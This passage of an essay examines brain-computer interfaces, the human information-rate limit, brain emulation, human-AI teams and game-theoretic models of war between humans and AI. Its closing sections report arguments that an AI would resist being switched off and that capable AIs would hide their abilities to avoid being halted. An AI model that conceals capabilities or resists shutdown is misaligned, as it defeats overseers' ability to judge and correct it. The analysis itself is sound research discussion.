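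Synchron's implant, the Stentrode, doesn't require opening the skull. It is a mesh tube like the stents that hold arteries open, and doctors guide it through the jugular vein to a blood vessel over the motor cortex. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that in a trial of six people, none had a device-related serious adverse event affecting the brain or blood vessels over a year, and that placing the implant took a median of 20 minutes. The signals are much coarser, but they have been good enough for pointing, clicking and sending messages.

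In November 2026 WIRED reported that Synchron had paused trials of its second-generation device because it didn't perform as expected in the first volunteers. According to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), the company blames the cable that carries signals from the implant to the electronics, and says that it found no safety problem and that the decision to pause was its own. Synchron is also cutting jobs and working on a device that will go "beyond the blood vessels." That plan suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company sees limits to what it can record from inside blood vessels.

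Ultrasound might remove the need for surgery. Active neurons need more blood, and functional ultrasound detects the change in flow. Biederman's new company, Bridge Neurotech, wants to do this through the intact skull with a wearable device, and in October 2026 it was enrolling volunteers for its first human study. Some of them will be people who have had part of the skull replaced with an implant. Bone distorts and absorbs ultrasound, so the study could show how much worse the signal is through an intact skull.

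Blood flow also lags behind the neural activity that causes it, typically by a second or more, and it blurs together the activity of many neurons. Ultrasound could therefore reveal a general state or a choice among a few options well before it could support fast typing. Merge Labs hopes its proteins will get around this. Another approach is to record the brain's magnetic fields, which have no such lag. Meta trained a decoder on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who each typed for ten hours in a magnetic brain scanner. However, the volunteers could move their fingers, and this kind of scanner can't be worn in daily life.

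### Why sending information in is harder

A device that reads the brain can be fairly imprecise and still work. When someone tries to move an arm, many neurons change their activity together, so a decoder can infer the movement from a small sample of them. If the decoder gets the movement slightly wrong, the user sees the cursor it controls drift and corrects it.

Writing information into the brain requires more precision than reading from it. To make someone see a face, a device would have to produce roughly the right pattern of activity in the right cells, but current from an electrode spreads to all the cells nearby, including ones with different functions. For most thoughts and memories, nobody knows which pattern to produce, and it probably differs from person to person.

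The most successful brain interface so far is the cochlear implant, which lets many deaf people follow speech with at most about two dozen electrodes. It stimulates the auditory nerve, which has a simple and well-understood layout in which different places along the cochlea correspond to different pitches. Deep brain stimulation also helps many people with Parkinson's disease, but its steady pulses adjust a faulty circuit rather than convey information.

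Attempts to restore vision have gone badly by comparison. In some forms of blindness the light-sensitive cells die while the nerve cells behind them survive, and several companies tried to stimulate those nerve cells with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work all the patients remained legally blind. The main companies have closed, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, received a designation in September 2024 that speeds up FDA review, but as of late October 2026 the company hadn't announced a date for a human trial.

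Writing a skill into the brain would be harder still. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses the example of playing the piano. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, reflexes and history of correcting mistakes, so copying it into a beginner would be of little use. Stimulation might still help people learn faster, by giving better feedback or making the brain more ready to change. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write in purely factual knowledge, and no one has come close to trying it.

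### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister argue that even if engineers solved all these problems and built a link as fast as anyone could want, people would communicate little faster, because they act on only about 10 bits of information per second.

They reach this number by asking how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time. An expert typist types 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. At one bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. Small variations in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, since they don't change the text. Speaking at a comfortable 160 words per minute comes to about 13 bits per second.

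Zheng and Meister test whether slow fingers and mouths hold people back by looking at contests in which people take in information first and act on it later. If slow muscles were the bottleneck, people should be able to take in information much faster than they can act on it, and in these contests they can't. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, at nearly 12 bits per second, and spent a similar time on the moves. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and the record holder for memorising binary digits took in only 5.

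The senses, by contrast, collect about a billion bits per second. The brain discards nearly all of it, and Zheng and Meister say they can't explain why behaviour is so slow. They think it feels fast because a person could think about any of a thousand things at any moment, which is easy to mistake for being able to think about all of them at once. They call this the "Musk illusion," after Elon Musk's complaint that fingers are too slow for communicating with a computer. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

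If they are right, Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits per second is already roughly at the limit for deliberate communication. Neuralink could still make typing and speech faster, and make the device more reliable and less effort to use, which would matter a great deal to someone with ALS. But an implant would do little to help a healthy person keep up with AI.

### How firm is the limit?

The number is quite uncertain. Zheng and Meister's table includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech in 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Speech appears at both 13 and 39, probably because the two calculations account differently for how predictable language is. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review other estimates, including one of about 52 for cognition, and conclude that such figures are accurate to within about an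 order of magnitude. A ceiling of 50 would leave some room above today's implants but would still be very low by the standards of computers.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that including them would raise it enormously. But he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks, which are the subject of Musk's argument.

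Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, has a commercial reason to defend fast interfaces, but he makes two good points in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. First, a device may need to record far more data than it sends. Angle compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate, even though the number takes only a few dozen bits. Second, people who have lost their sight or movement want the experience back, and a verbal description isn't a substitute. Angle imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. The player's decision takes only one bit to send, so a paralysed player could win by sending it to a robot, but would miss most of what makes the game fun.

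Both points are reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't support the argument that people need implants to keep pace with AI. Angle more or less concedes this when he writes that the best candidate for replacement may be our thinking.

A more promising objection is that all the measurements come from people doing ordinary tasks with ordinary bodies. Jiang notes that they don't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the hands. A device could also collect information that the user never chose to send. A good enough implant might detect that someone is confused, has noticed an error or is undecided between two words. An AI tutor that could detect exactly when its student stopped following would be better than one that had to wait for a question.

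This seems to be the best case for a fast link between a healthy person and an AI, but someone has to confirm which signals the person means to send. A word can be active in the brain because a person is about to say it, is reading it, or has decided not to say it. Communication slows down again if the user has to confirm each message consciously, but if the AI does it instead, it may act on thoughts the user hadn't endorsed, which raises problems of control and mental privacy.

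Musk wrote on 30 October 2026 that Neuralink's implant would outpace the fastest human speech and typing within a few years. That would be a fair test of Zheng and Meister's view that the body isn't the bottleneck. Their estimate is rough, so slightly outpacing a fast talker wouldn't refute their view. But if a user composed original text at 1,200 words per minute, or 100 bits per second, that would show the body had been the bottleneck.

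### Where uploading stands

Uploading would need much more information than any interface collects. Researchers who want to reproduce a brain in a computer distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory, or would lack it for the same reason the writer did.

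To build an emulation, researchers have to map the brain's wiring, record its activity, and turn both into a working model. Mapping has progressed fastest. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and for several adult fruit flies, which each have well over 100,000. They have also imaged whole brains of zebrafish larvae in enough detail to see individual synapses (the connections between neurons), and by late 2025 they were correcting errors in the maps made from those images.

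AI now traces neurons through stacks of microscope images. Together with better microscopes, this has cut the cost of mapping a neuron from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons of a human brain would cost $10 trillion. The true figure would be higher, because human neurons are larger and more intricate than those of a zebrafish larva. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to one cent per neuron.

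Computer models of the worm now reproduce some of its behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known activity of certain circuits. Researchers have also run simulations that approach the human brain in size, but these use simplified neurons and are not based on a human wiring diagram, since none exists. They show that computers can run a network that large, but not whether it would think like a person.

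The biggest gap is in recording. No method has captured the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. Researchers can record about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but with methods that blur the timing of spikes. Wiring alone doesn't determine how a brain behaves, because the strength of a synapse depends on molecules that standard electron microscopes mostly don't show, and chemical signals can change what a whole circuit does. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which of these details an emulation can safely leave out.

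Better AI could probably do most of the error-correction that slows brain mapping, and it might learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, which would reduce the need to record every neuron in a living brain. But researchers would first have to show that this inference works in worms and flies, by gathering wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animals. Such datasets are extremely rare. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

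Today's mapping methods also require a dead brain, which technicians preserve, slice and image. The step-by-step replacement Moravec imagined would need the same information from an awake patient, so it is even further off.

### The distance to Kurzweil's interface

Zheng and Meister's limit applies less to Kurzweil's proposal than to Musk's. Musk wants faster communication between a person and a computer. Kurzweil wants to add artificial cortex, and two parts of a brain can exchange far more information than a person can say or type. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cortical neuron carries about 10 bits per second, so a million connections might carry 10 million bits per second. If the brain could learn to use those connections, they might change how a person thinks and not only speed up communication.

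This makes Kurzweil's proposal more interesting than Musk's, but much harder to build. It would need millions of connections that carry signals both ways, whereas Neuralink's electrodes only record, and only from the motor cortex.

The number of electrodes has also grown more slowly than his forecast requires. If it had doubled every 14 to 19 months since January 2024, an implant would now have between 3,700 and 5,800 electrodes. Neuralink plans to reach 3,000. To catch up by the end of 2039, engineers would now have to double the number every 12 to 16 months.

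Electrode counts could mislead if ultrasound, nanoparticles or a design from a future AI makes electrodes obsolete. None of these has yet matched an ordinary implant in a person. Neuralink, which is well ahead of them in human trials, told Bloomberg that it hopes to put a device in its first healthy person by 2030 (*Musk's Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant*, 2025). Kurzweil expects the neocortex to be connected to the cloud between 2030 and 2040.

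## Would the human part of a merged mind still contribute?

If engineers connected a brain to millions of artificial neurons, the artificial half of the merged mind would run much faster than the biological half. Kurzweil counts this speed as a benefit of merging. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon objected that the fast half would have to wait whenever it needed something from the slow half, so an AI with no brain attached would outperform the merged mind. People who merged to keep up would then fall behind anyway.

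The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted implants for a related reason in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large area of cortex specialises in making sense of them. Sending in more information would do little for thinking unless the parts of the brain that use it, which are nearly the whole brain, improved too. Bostrom concludes that an enhanced person would need an artificial replacement for the whole brain. Anyone who could build that would already have human-level AI, and could run it on a computer without brain surgery.

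Kurzweil could reply that he wants to add artificial cortex as well as information. But then the artificial part does more and more of the thinking, and it becomes harder to see what the brain contributes.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that if one part of a job stays slow, it limits the whole job, however fast the rest becomes. He was discussing computers with many processors, but the formula that bears his name applies just as well to a person working with a machine:

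speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a project would take a person 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are judgements that a human brain must still make. A machine does the other 90 hours of work 1,000 times faster, in about five and a half minutes. The project now takes about ten hours and five minutes, which is only about 9.9 times faster. An AI that did all the work at the machine's speed would finish in six minutes.

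| Share of the work that passes through a human | Speed-up if the machine is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if it is a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Running several projects at once doesn't solve this, because each one still needs ten hours of the same person's time. A better interface might help, but only if the person was spending those hours communicating rather than thinking. Cutting the ten hours to five would make the project run nearly 20 times faster than at the start. But if Zheng and Meister are right about the limit of 10 bits per second, people already communicate about as fast as they can decide what to communicate.

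The other way to gain speed is to reduce the human share of the work by giving the machine bigger jobs that need no more human judgement than the small ones did. Ten hours of judgement are 10 per cent of a 100-hour project but only 0.1 per cent of a 10,000-hour one.

Amdahl's law covers how long a job takes, not the quality of the result. If the ten human hours made the result much better, a slower merged mind could still be worth having. So the objection depends on whether people can improve the work of an AI that is better at it than they are.

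### Experiments on human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well they did it together. The paper compared the combination with whichever of the two was better alone, since someone who only wanted the best result could use that one.

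Hedges' g divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of the scores and corrects for small samples, so that experiments with different scoring systems can be compared. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

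The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, the combination scored 0.46 higher than the people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. Two tasks from the same group of experimenters show both outcomes. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems in the review. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, and that people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments.

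If that is right, it's a serious problem for anyone who hopes to merge with a superintelligence, since the AI would be better than they are at nearly everything and a faster link to it wouldn't help them judge when to overrule it.

The kind of task mattered too. Teams showed a loss when they had to choose among fixed options (−0.27) and an apparent gain when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Creative work may be easier to divide between human and machine because it often combines a few inspired choices with a lot of routine work.

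Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor review in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers, reading them and extracting the numbers, and the review will update automatically as new experiments appear.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
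|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss looks larger in the newer review, but the margins of error overlap, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The second comparison uses just 54 experiments, because most researchers never test the AI alone. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably has few tests of the strongest models of 2026. Its most useful finding for designing a merged mind is that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, and the experiments in which they divided the work may have differed from the others in some other way.

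In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where people could help GPT-5-mini, a fairly recent model. They gave the model and more than 420 people questions that tested knowledge and the ability to read long documents and detect deception. For each question, a program chose either the AI's answer or the human one, based on how confident the AI and the human were. This combination scored 69.3 per cent, and the AI alone scored 68.9.

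The AI was wrong and the human answer right in only 8.9 per cent of cases. A program that always chose correctly between the two answers could therefore have raised the score to about 78 per cent, a worthwhile gain. The actual program fell far short of that because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. When Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which its confidence was low, people improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions and didn't get significantly better at catching its mistakes. The participants came from an online panel, so specialists would probably have corrected more of the AI's answers, but GPT-5-mini was also much weaker than the best models of 2026.

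A lasting union might do better than these teams because the human would get more feedback. Most participants work with an AI for a single session and never learn which of their answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 review and finds tentative signs that teams did better when people got such feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. Someone who had shared a mind with an AI for ten years would have had a great deal of feedback, but the AI would also have improved over that time.

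### Chess

Chess players have long worked with machines as the machines improved. In the late 1990s the grandmaster Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player consults a computer. Organisers later held "freestyle" tournaments that allowed any kind of help, and people called the human-computer teams centaurs. Those who argued that people would stay valuable by working with AI often cited these teams.

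Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used a stronger program from 2013 to compare 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by computers playing alone in those years. He reports in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* that the human-computer teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the move that the stronger program preferred. On two measures of how serious the players' errors were, the teams did slightly worse than the computers. So the partnership was of some benefit in its best years, though how much depends on the measure.

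The human partner's usefulness in centaur chess didn't last. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human usually contributed little chess judgement. The person's job was to decide which program to follow when several disagreed, and eventually the programs became so strong that this stopped helping. Later, a new generation of programs built on quite different principles made choosing between programs worthwhile again, but by then a program made the choice.

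The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), thinks human-machine teams were useful for barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. A commenter objected that one can't generalise so easily from games with limited options and no hidden information to everything people do. Branwen replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had made the same generalisation while it suited them.

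Branwen has a point about consistency, but the commenter is right that chess is unusual. The rules define winning, so nobody has to tell the machine what to aim for. A human partner can only suggest better moves or choose better between moves, and neither helps once the machine finds better moves by itself. In most other work, someone also has to decide what result they want.

### What people contribute in 2026

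AI research is a good place to check whether humans still contribute, because AI companies have strong reasons to automate it. In October 2026 Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on its new model. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the main figures. AI writes more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still need a human to steer or contribute. People also choose research directions, design experiments and work out what went wrong in training. The company found no significant speed-up of its research as a whole.

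This is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts. If writing code took up a quarter of the time in a research project and AI made it instantaneous, the project would run only a third faster. The slow part doesn't have to be human, though. Researchers also wait for experiments to run, and a faster brain wouldn't shorten that wait.

The 88 per cent doesn't show that people were needed for all those changes, since an engineer may step in out of caution or habit. It is also falling, as the share of changes that DeepMind handed over entirely to AI rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. That share would pass half in early 2028 if it kept growing by the same proportion, or in 2030 if it kept adding the same number of percentage points, but two data points are too few to tell which is closer. In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improving AI with much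 of the company's recent progress, but he expects human oversight to remain essential as the risks grow, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

The human share could be much smaller in work that software can check. Suppose one researcher asked dozens of AI agents to turn a known mathematical proof into a form that a computer can verify. The goal would be clear from the start, and the software would test every step, so the researcher wouldn't have to check each line. One person could then direct a great deal of reasoning without a brain implant, though few projects would be this easy to hand over.

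People may keep some advantages for longer. In July 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* listed reliability over long projects, real novelty, knowing how sure to be, and learning from few examples. But an AI can overtake people in any of these abilities, as it did in chess.

### Supplying aims instead of speed

A defender of merging can accept all this and reply that the human part's role is to want things, not to be fast or skilled. In Musk's three-layer picture of the mind, the limbic system reasons much less well than the cortex, yet much of what the cortex does serves the limbic system's drives. A merged person's brain might likewise supply the desires that the AI serves.

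In *SRG 4*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant thought that a team of people with ever better AI could become superintelligent without limit. Another pointed out that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed, but said the AI wouldn't use its abilities without human initiative.

That reply is weaker now that AI agents can pursue long projects with little prompting. A better reply is that aims matter because of who holds them. An architect's client may know nothing about building, and the architect could easily choose the number of bedrooms, but the client's wishes still count because the client will live there. Xu and colleagues make the related point that supervising AI needs human judgement, especially in situations the system hasn't met before, because whether it is behaving as people intend is partly a question about people.

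But a human part that only sets aims hardly needs an implant. Communicating a choice of one option out of a million takes about 20 bits, or two seconds at a person's rate of 10 bits per second. Making the choice may take weeks, and a faster connection doesn't speed that up. An implant might help if, as Ball hopes, it could detect preferences that its user has trouble putting into words.

People also rarely specify their aims completely in advance. Suppose an AI can do a year of human work, about 2,000 hours, in two hours, but has to ask its user 100 questions about their preferences along the way. If the user takes five minutes to answer each one, the job takes more than ten hours, most of it spent waiting. The AI could guess the answers instead, and if it knew the user well, it might guess nearly all of them correctly. It would then finish in little more than two hours, but the user would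 have decided very little.

A merged person faces the same trade-off as someone typing at a desk. Either could nearly match the speed of an independent AI by setting a few broad aims and leaving the rest to the machine. The human part can still contribute something that matters by setting those aims, but this gives people no competitive reason to merge, since they can do it just as well without merging.

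### Growing more brain

If the brain is the bottleneck, one response is to enlarge it. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares electronic implants, brain organoids and a combination of the two as ways for a person to keep up with AI. Brain organoids are pieces of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. The paper is purely theoretical.

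Kitamura lets the computing power of the electronic part grow without limit, but he assumes that any processing that directly determines whether a person has validly agreed to something must take place in that person's own brain. The brain can handle only so much information from the machine, which limits how much the person can authentically agree to, however powerful the machine becomes. This bottleneck is like the one in Amdahl's law, except that it restricts what the person can really decide instead of how fast the work goes.

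Adding living tissue raises the ceiling, because Kitamura counts the tissue as part of the brain. It also puts the person's identity at risk, and he assumes the risk grows with the amount of tissue. He therefore favours a hybrid, in which electronics do some of the extra work so that the person needs less tissue. In his scenario, people with ordinary brains can compete with AI at first. Once AI overtakes them, they can keep up by adding implants, tissue or both. Eventually AI passes the ceiling for implants, and only people with added tissue can still compete.

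The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but some of them are doubtful. Kitamura assumes that AI improves exponentially and that, with good enough engineering, tissue can grow without limit. If AI's ability doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. If a person's capacity rose in proportion to the weight of the tissue, matching that growth with tissue alone would take well over a tonne of it. The tissue would also run at the speed of living cells, so more of it might let someone consider more things at once but wouldn't speed up a chain of thought in which each step depends on the last.

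It also isn't clear why lab-grown tissue should count as the person's own brain when a chip doing the same job would not. Clark and Chalmers would say the material doesn't matter if the job is the same. If they are right, a well-integrated chip could take part in consent too, and Kitamura's ceiling for implants would disappear. But if only the original brain can consent, added tissue wouldn't raise the ceiling.

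The choice is a long way off. Kitamura notes that researchers have only begun to combine organoids with electronics and have yet to implant the combination in a human brain.

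## Would merging remove the causes of conflict between humans and AI?

A merger that gave people no edge in speed or skill could still be worth having if it prevented a war. Altman made this case in his 2017 post. He described humans and AI as two species that both want to be "the dominant species on the planet and beyond." Since only one can be, he expected conflict, and he hoped instead for one team whose members all care about each other's well-being. In steps:

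1. Humans and advanced AI will both want to be dominant.
2. Only one of them can be.
3. Two species that want what only one can have will fight over it.
4. Merging would turn humans and AI into one team with nothing to fight over.
5. Therefore merging would prevent the fight.

The argument only works if Altman uses "conflict" to mean violence or the threat of it. The word can also mean ordinary rivalry, but rivals who settle their differences peacefully don't need to merge.

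### Does an AI have to want dominance?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, sees no reason for AIs to have destructive drives unless people build them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that stories of AI takeover project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes both and replies that nobody has to build such drives in, because they follow from other goals. A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. Russell's article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* argues that a superintelligent machine would also foresee that people might try to switch it off and would take steps to stop them.

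This gives almost any AI some reason to protect itself and gather resources, but how strong that reason is depends on the AI's goal. An AI that only has to fetch one coffee benefits very little from gaining more power or resources. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, therefore distinguishes goals that more resources always advance from goals that an AI can fully satisfy. An AI that can achieve its goal without taking anything people have can leave them alone.

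Altman's assumption that AI would want to be the dominant species is too strong, because even an AI that wanted unlimited electricity need not care about dominance. But a weaker assumption would still be enough for a serious conflict of interest. Humans and AI may want the same land and energy, and people may want to keep an off switch that the AI has reason to disable.

### Can the two sides share?

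Altman also assumes that only one side can have what both want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) discusses such disputes, including the one over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Two princes can't both be king, but in principle they could take turns or draw lots, or one could pay the other to withdraw. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war.

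Powell (2006) goes further and argues that disputes over indivisible things are really problems of trust. If two claimants each have an even chance of winning a war, they could toss a coin instead and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser might not accept the result.

Humans and AI could divide dominance between them, because it consists of many separate things, including land, energy and the power to make particular decisions. Whether each side could trust the other to keep to the division therefore matters more than whether only one can be dominant.

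### Why rivals usually settle

Fearon's model of war starts from the fact that fighting is costly. Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability p. The war would cost A an amount c<sub>A</sub> and B an amount c<sub>B</sub>. Then:

- A expects p − c<sub>A</sub> from war.
- B expects 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> from war.
- Both prefer peace if A's share is more than p − c<sub>A</sub> and less than p + c<sub>B</sub>.

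Suppose an AI would win a war against humanity with probability 0.3, and fighting would make each side lose 0.1 of what is at stake, whoever wins. The AI expects 0.2 from war and humans expect 0.6, so both do better with any split that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.4. The width of that range equals their combined losses from fighting, because that is what they save by avoiding war.

Wanting the same thing isn't enough to explain a war. Fearon thinks rational opponents fight mainly because they have private information they can't credibly share, or because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain.

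Private information matters because each side has a reason to lie about its strength. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but it couldn't correct Russia's mistake. The Russians would have suspected a bluff, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. In the AI example, suppose the AI believes its chance of winning is 0.6, while humans believe the AI's chance is 0.3. The AI will demand at least 0.5 and humans will offer at most 0.4, so no deal is acceptable to both.

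Fearon illustrates the problem of trust with two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models humans and AI in much the same way. Human authorities either trust the AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI stands to gain from confrontation, the only stable outcome is that both sides attack.

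But neither side in that game can offer the other anything, so the game leaves out the bargains that usually prevent wars. Fearon also doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. Europe's leaders in 1914 thought this advantage was very large, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks the advantage more often makes other causes of war worse by shrinking the range of deals that both sides would keep.

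### How an AI war might start

Simon Goldstein (2025), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AIs that have their own goals, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. They wouldn't need a government to start a war, since a loosely organised group could fight a guerrilla campaign inside existing states. Goldstein gives three main reasons for thinking such a conflict would be unusually likely to turn violent.

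Humans and AIs would probably disagree about who would win a war between them. AIs' test scores don't translate into a chance of military victory, and there has never been such a war to learn from. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain with them.

The balance of power would also shift, perhaps very quickly, because larger training runs make AI more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI can help improve AI. Rivals can often handle a gradual shift by bargaining, but sudden shifts are more dangerous. Some bargains would also shift the balance. For example, an AI that agreed to have an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute.

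The third problem is how far a war would spread once it began. Human enemies often observe limits that both can recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas, and each side holds back partly because the other could retaliate in kind. An AI may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs, and its data centres may be in human cities.

Goldstein accepts that we can learn little from the model about AI vastly stronger than humanity. People don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill, because the ants can't do them serious harm. If an AI would win with probability 0.99 and lose almost nothing by fighting, a peaceful split is still possible in theory, but it gives humans a share of at most 0.01 plus the little that the AI would lose by fighting.

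### Why a rising AI can't make a believable promise

A shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose the stakes are worth 1 in each of three periods. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.3 in the first period and 0.8 after that. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period, and a side that wins in the first period keeps the full stakes for all three periods.

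If humans fight at once, they expect 0.6 per period, or 1.8 over the three periods. If they choose peace, they can get at most 1 in the first period, which is everything. After that, the AI expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per period from war and will accept nothing less, so humans get at most 0.3 in each of the last two periods. Peace therefore gives humans at most 1.6 in total, so they do better by attacking at once.

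| What happens | Humans, by period | Total for humans | Total for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans attack at once | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Peace on the best later terms the AI would accept | 1, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Peace, with the AI dictating the later terms | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both sides somehow hold the AI to a share of 0.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Both sides would do better under the deal in the last row than in a war. The AI could sincerely promise to take only 0.3 throughout. But from the second period on it could get more than twice as much by fighting, so humans have no reason to believe the promise. As Fearon points out, the declining side in such a case attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, and no Russian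 promise could have reassured them.

The result is fairly sensitive to the numbers. If the AI's chance rose to less than 0.7 instead of 0.8, or if each side lost more than 0.14 per period to war instead of 0.1, some peaceful path would be better for humans than attacking.

The example also assumes that:

- each side acts as a single party and knows the true chances
- neither minds taking risks
- both care as much about later periods as about the first
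- one war settles the matter for good.

Fearon's own version has infinitely many periods, and later ones count for less. It includes the losses from war only once, and the rising side dictates the terms.

The example's treatment of defeat is probably its least realistic part. It assumes that the losing side gets no share of what is in dispute and also bears its losses from the war, but defeat by an AI could mean extinction. People who saw extinction as far worse than getting nothing would be more willing to accept peace on bad terms.

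Humans might also do better by stopping the AI from becoming stronger than by going to war. Mohseni models this choice. In the example above, freezing the AI's chance at 0.3 would let both sides keep to a share between 0.2 and 0.4 indefinitely. But people would have to know when to stop the AI. Mohseni proves that if an AI loses little by concealing its abilities, concealment is hard to detect, and people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then every highly capable AI will hide its abilities. This includes aligned AIs, provided they value continuing to operate, so hiding isn't evidence of bad intentions. The proof also assumes that highly capable AIs aren't too common.

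### What merging would change

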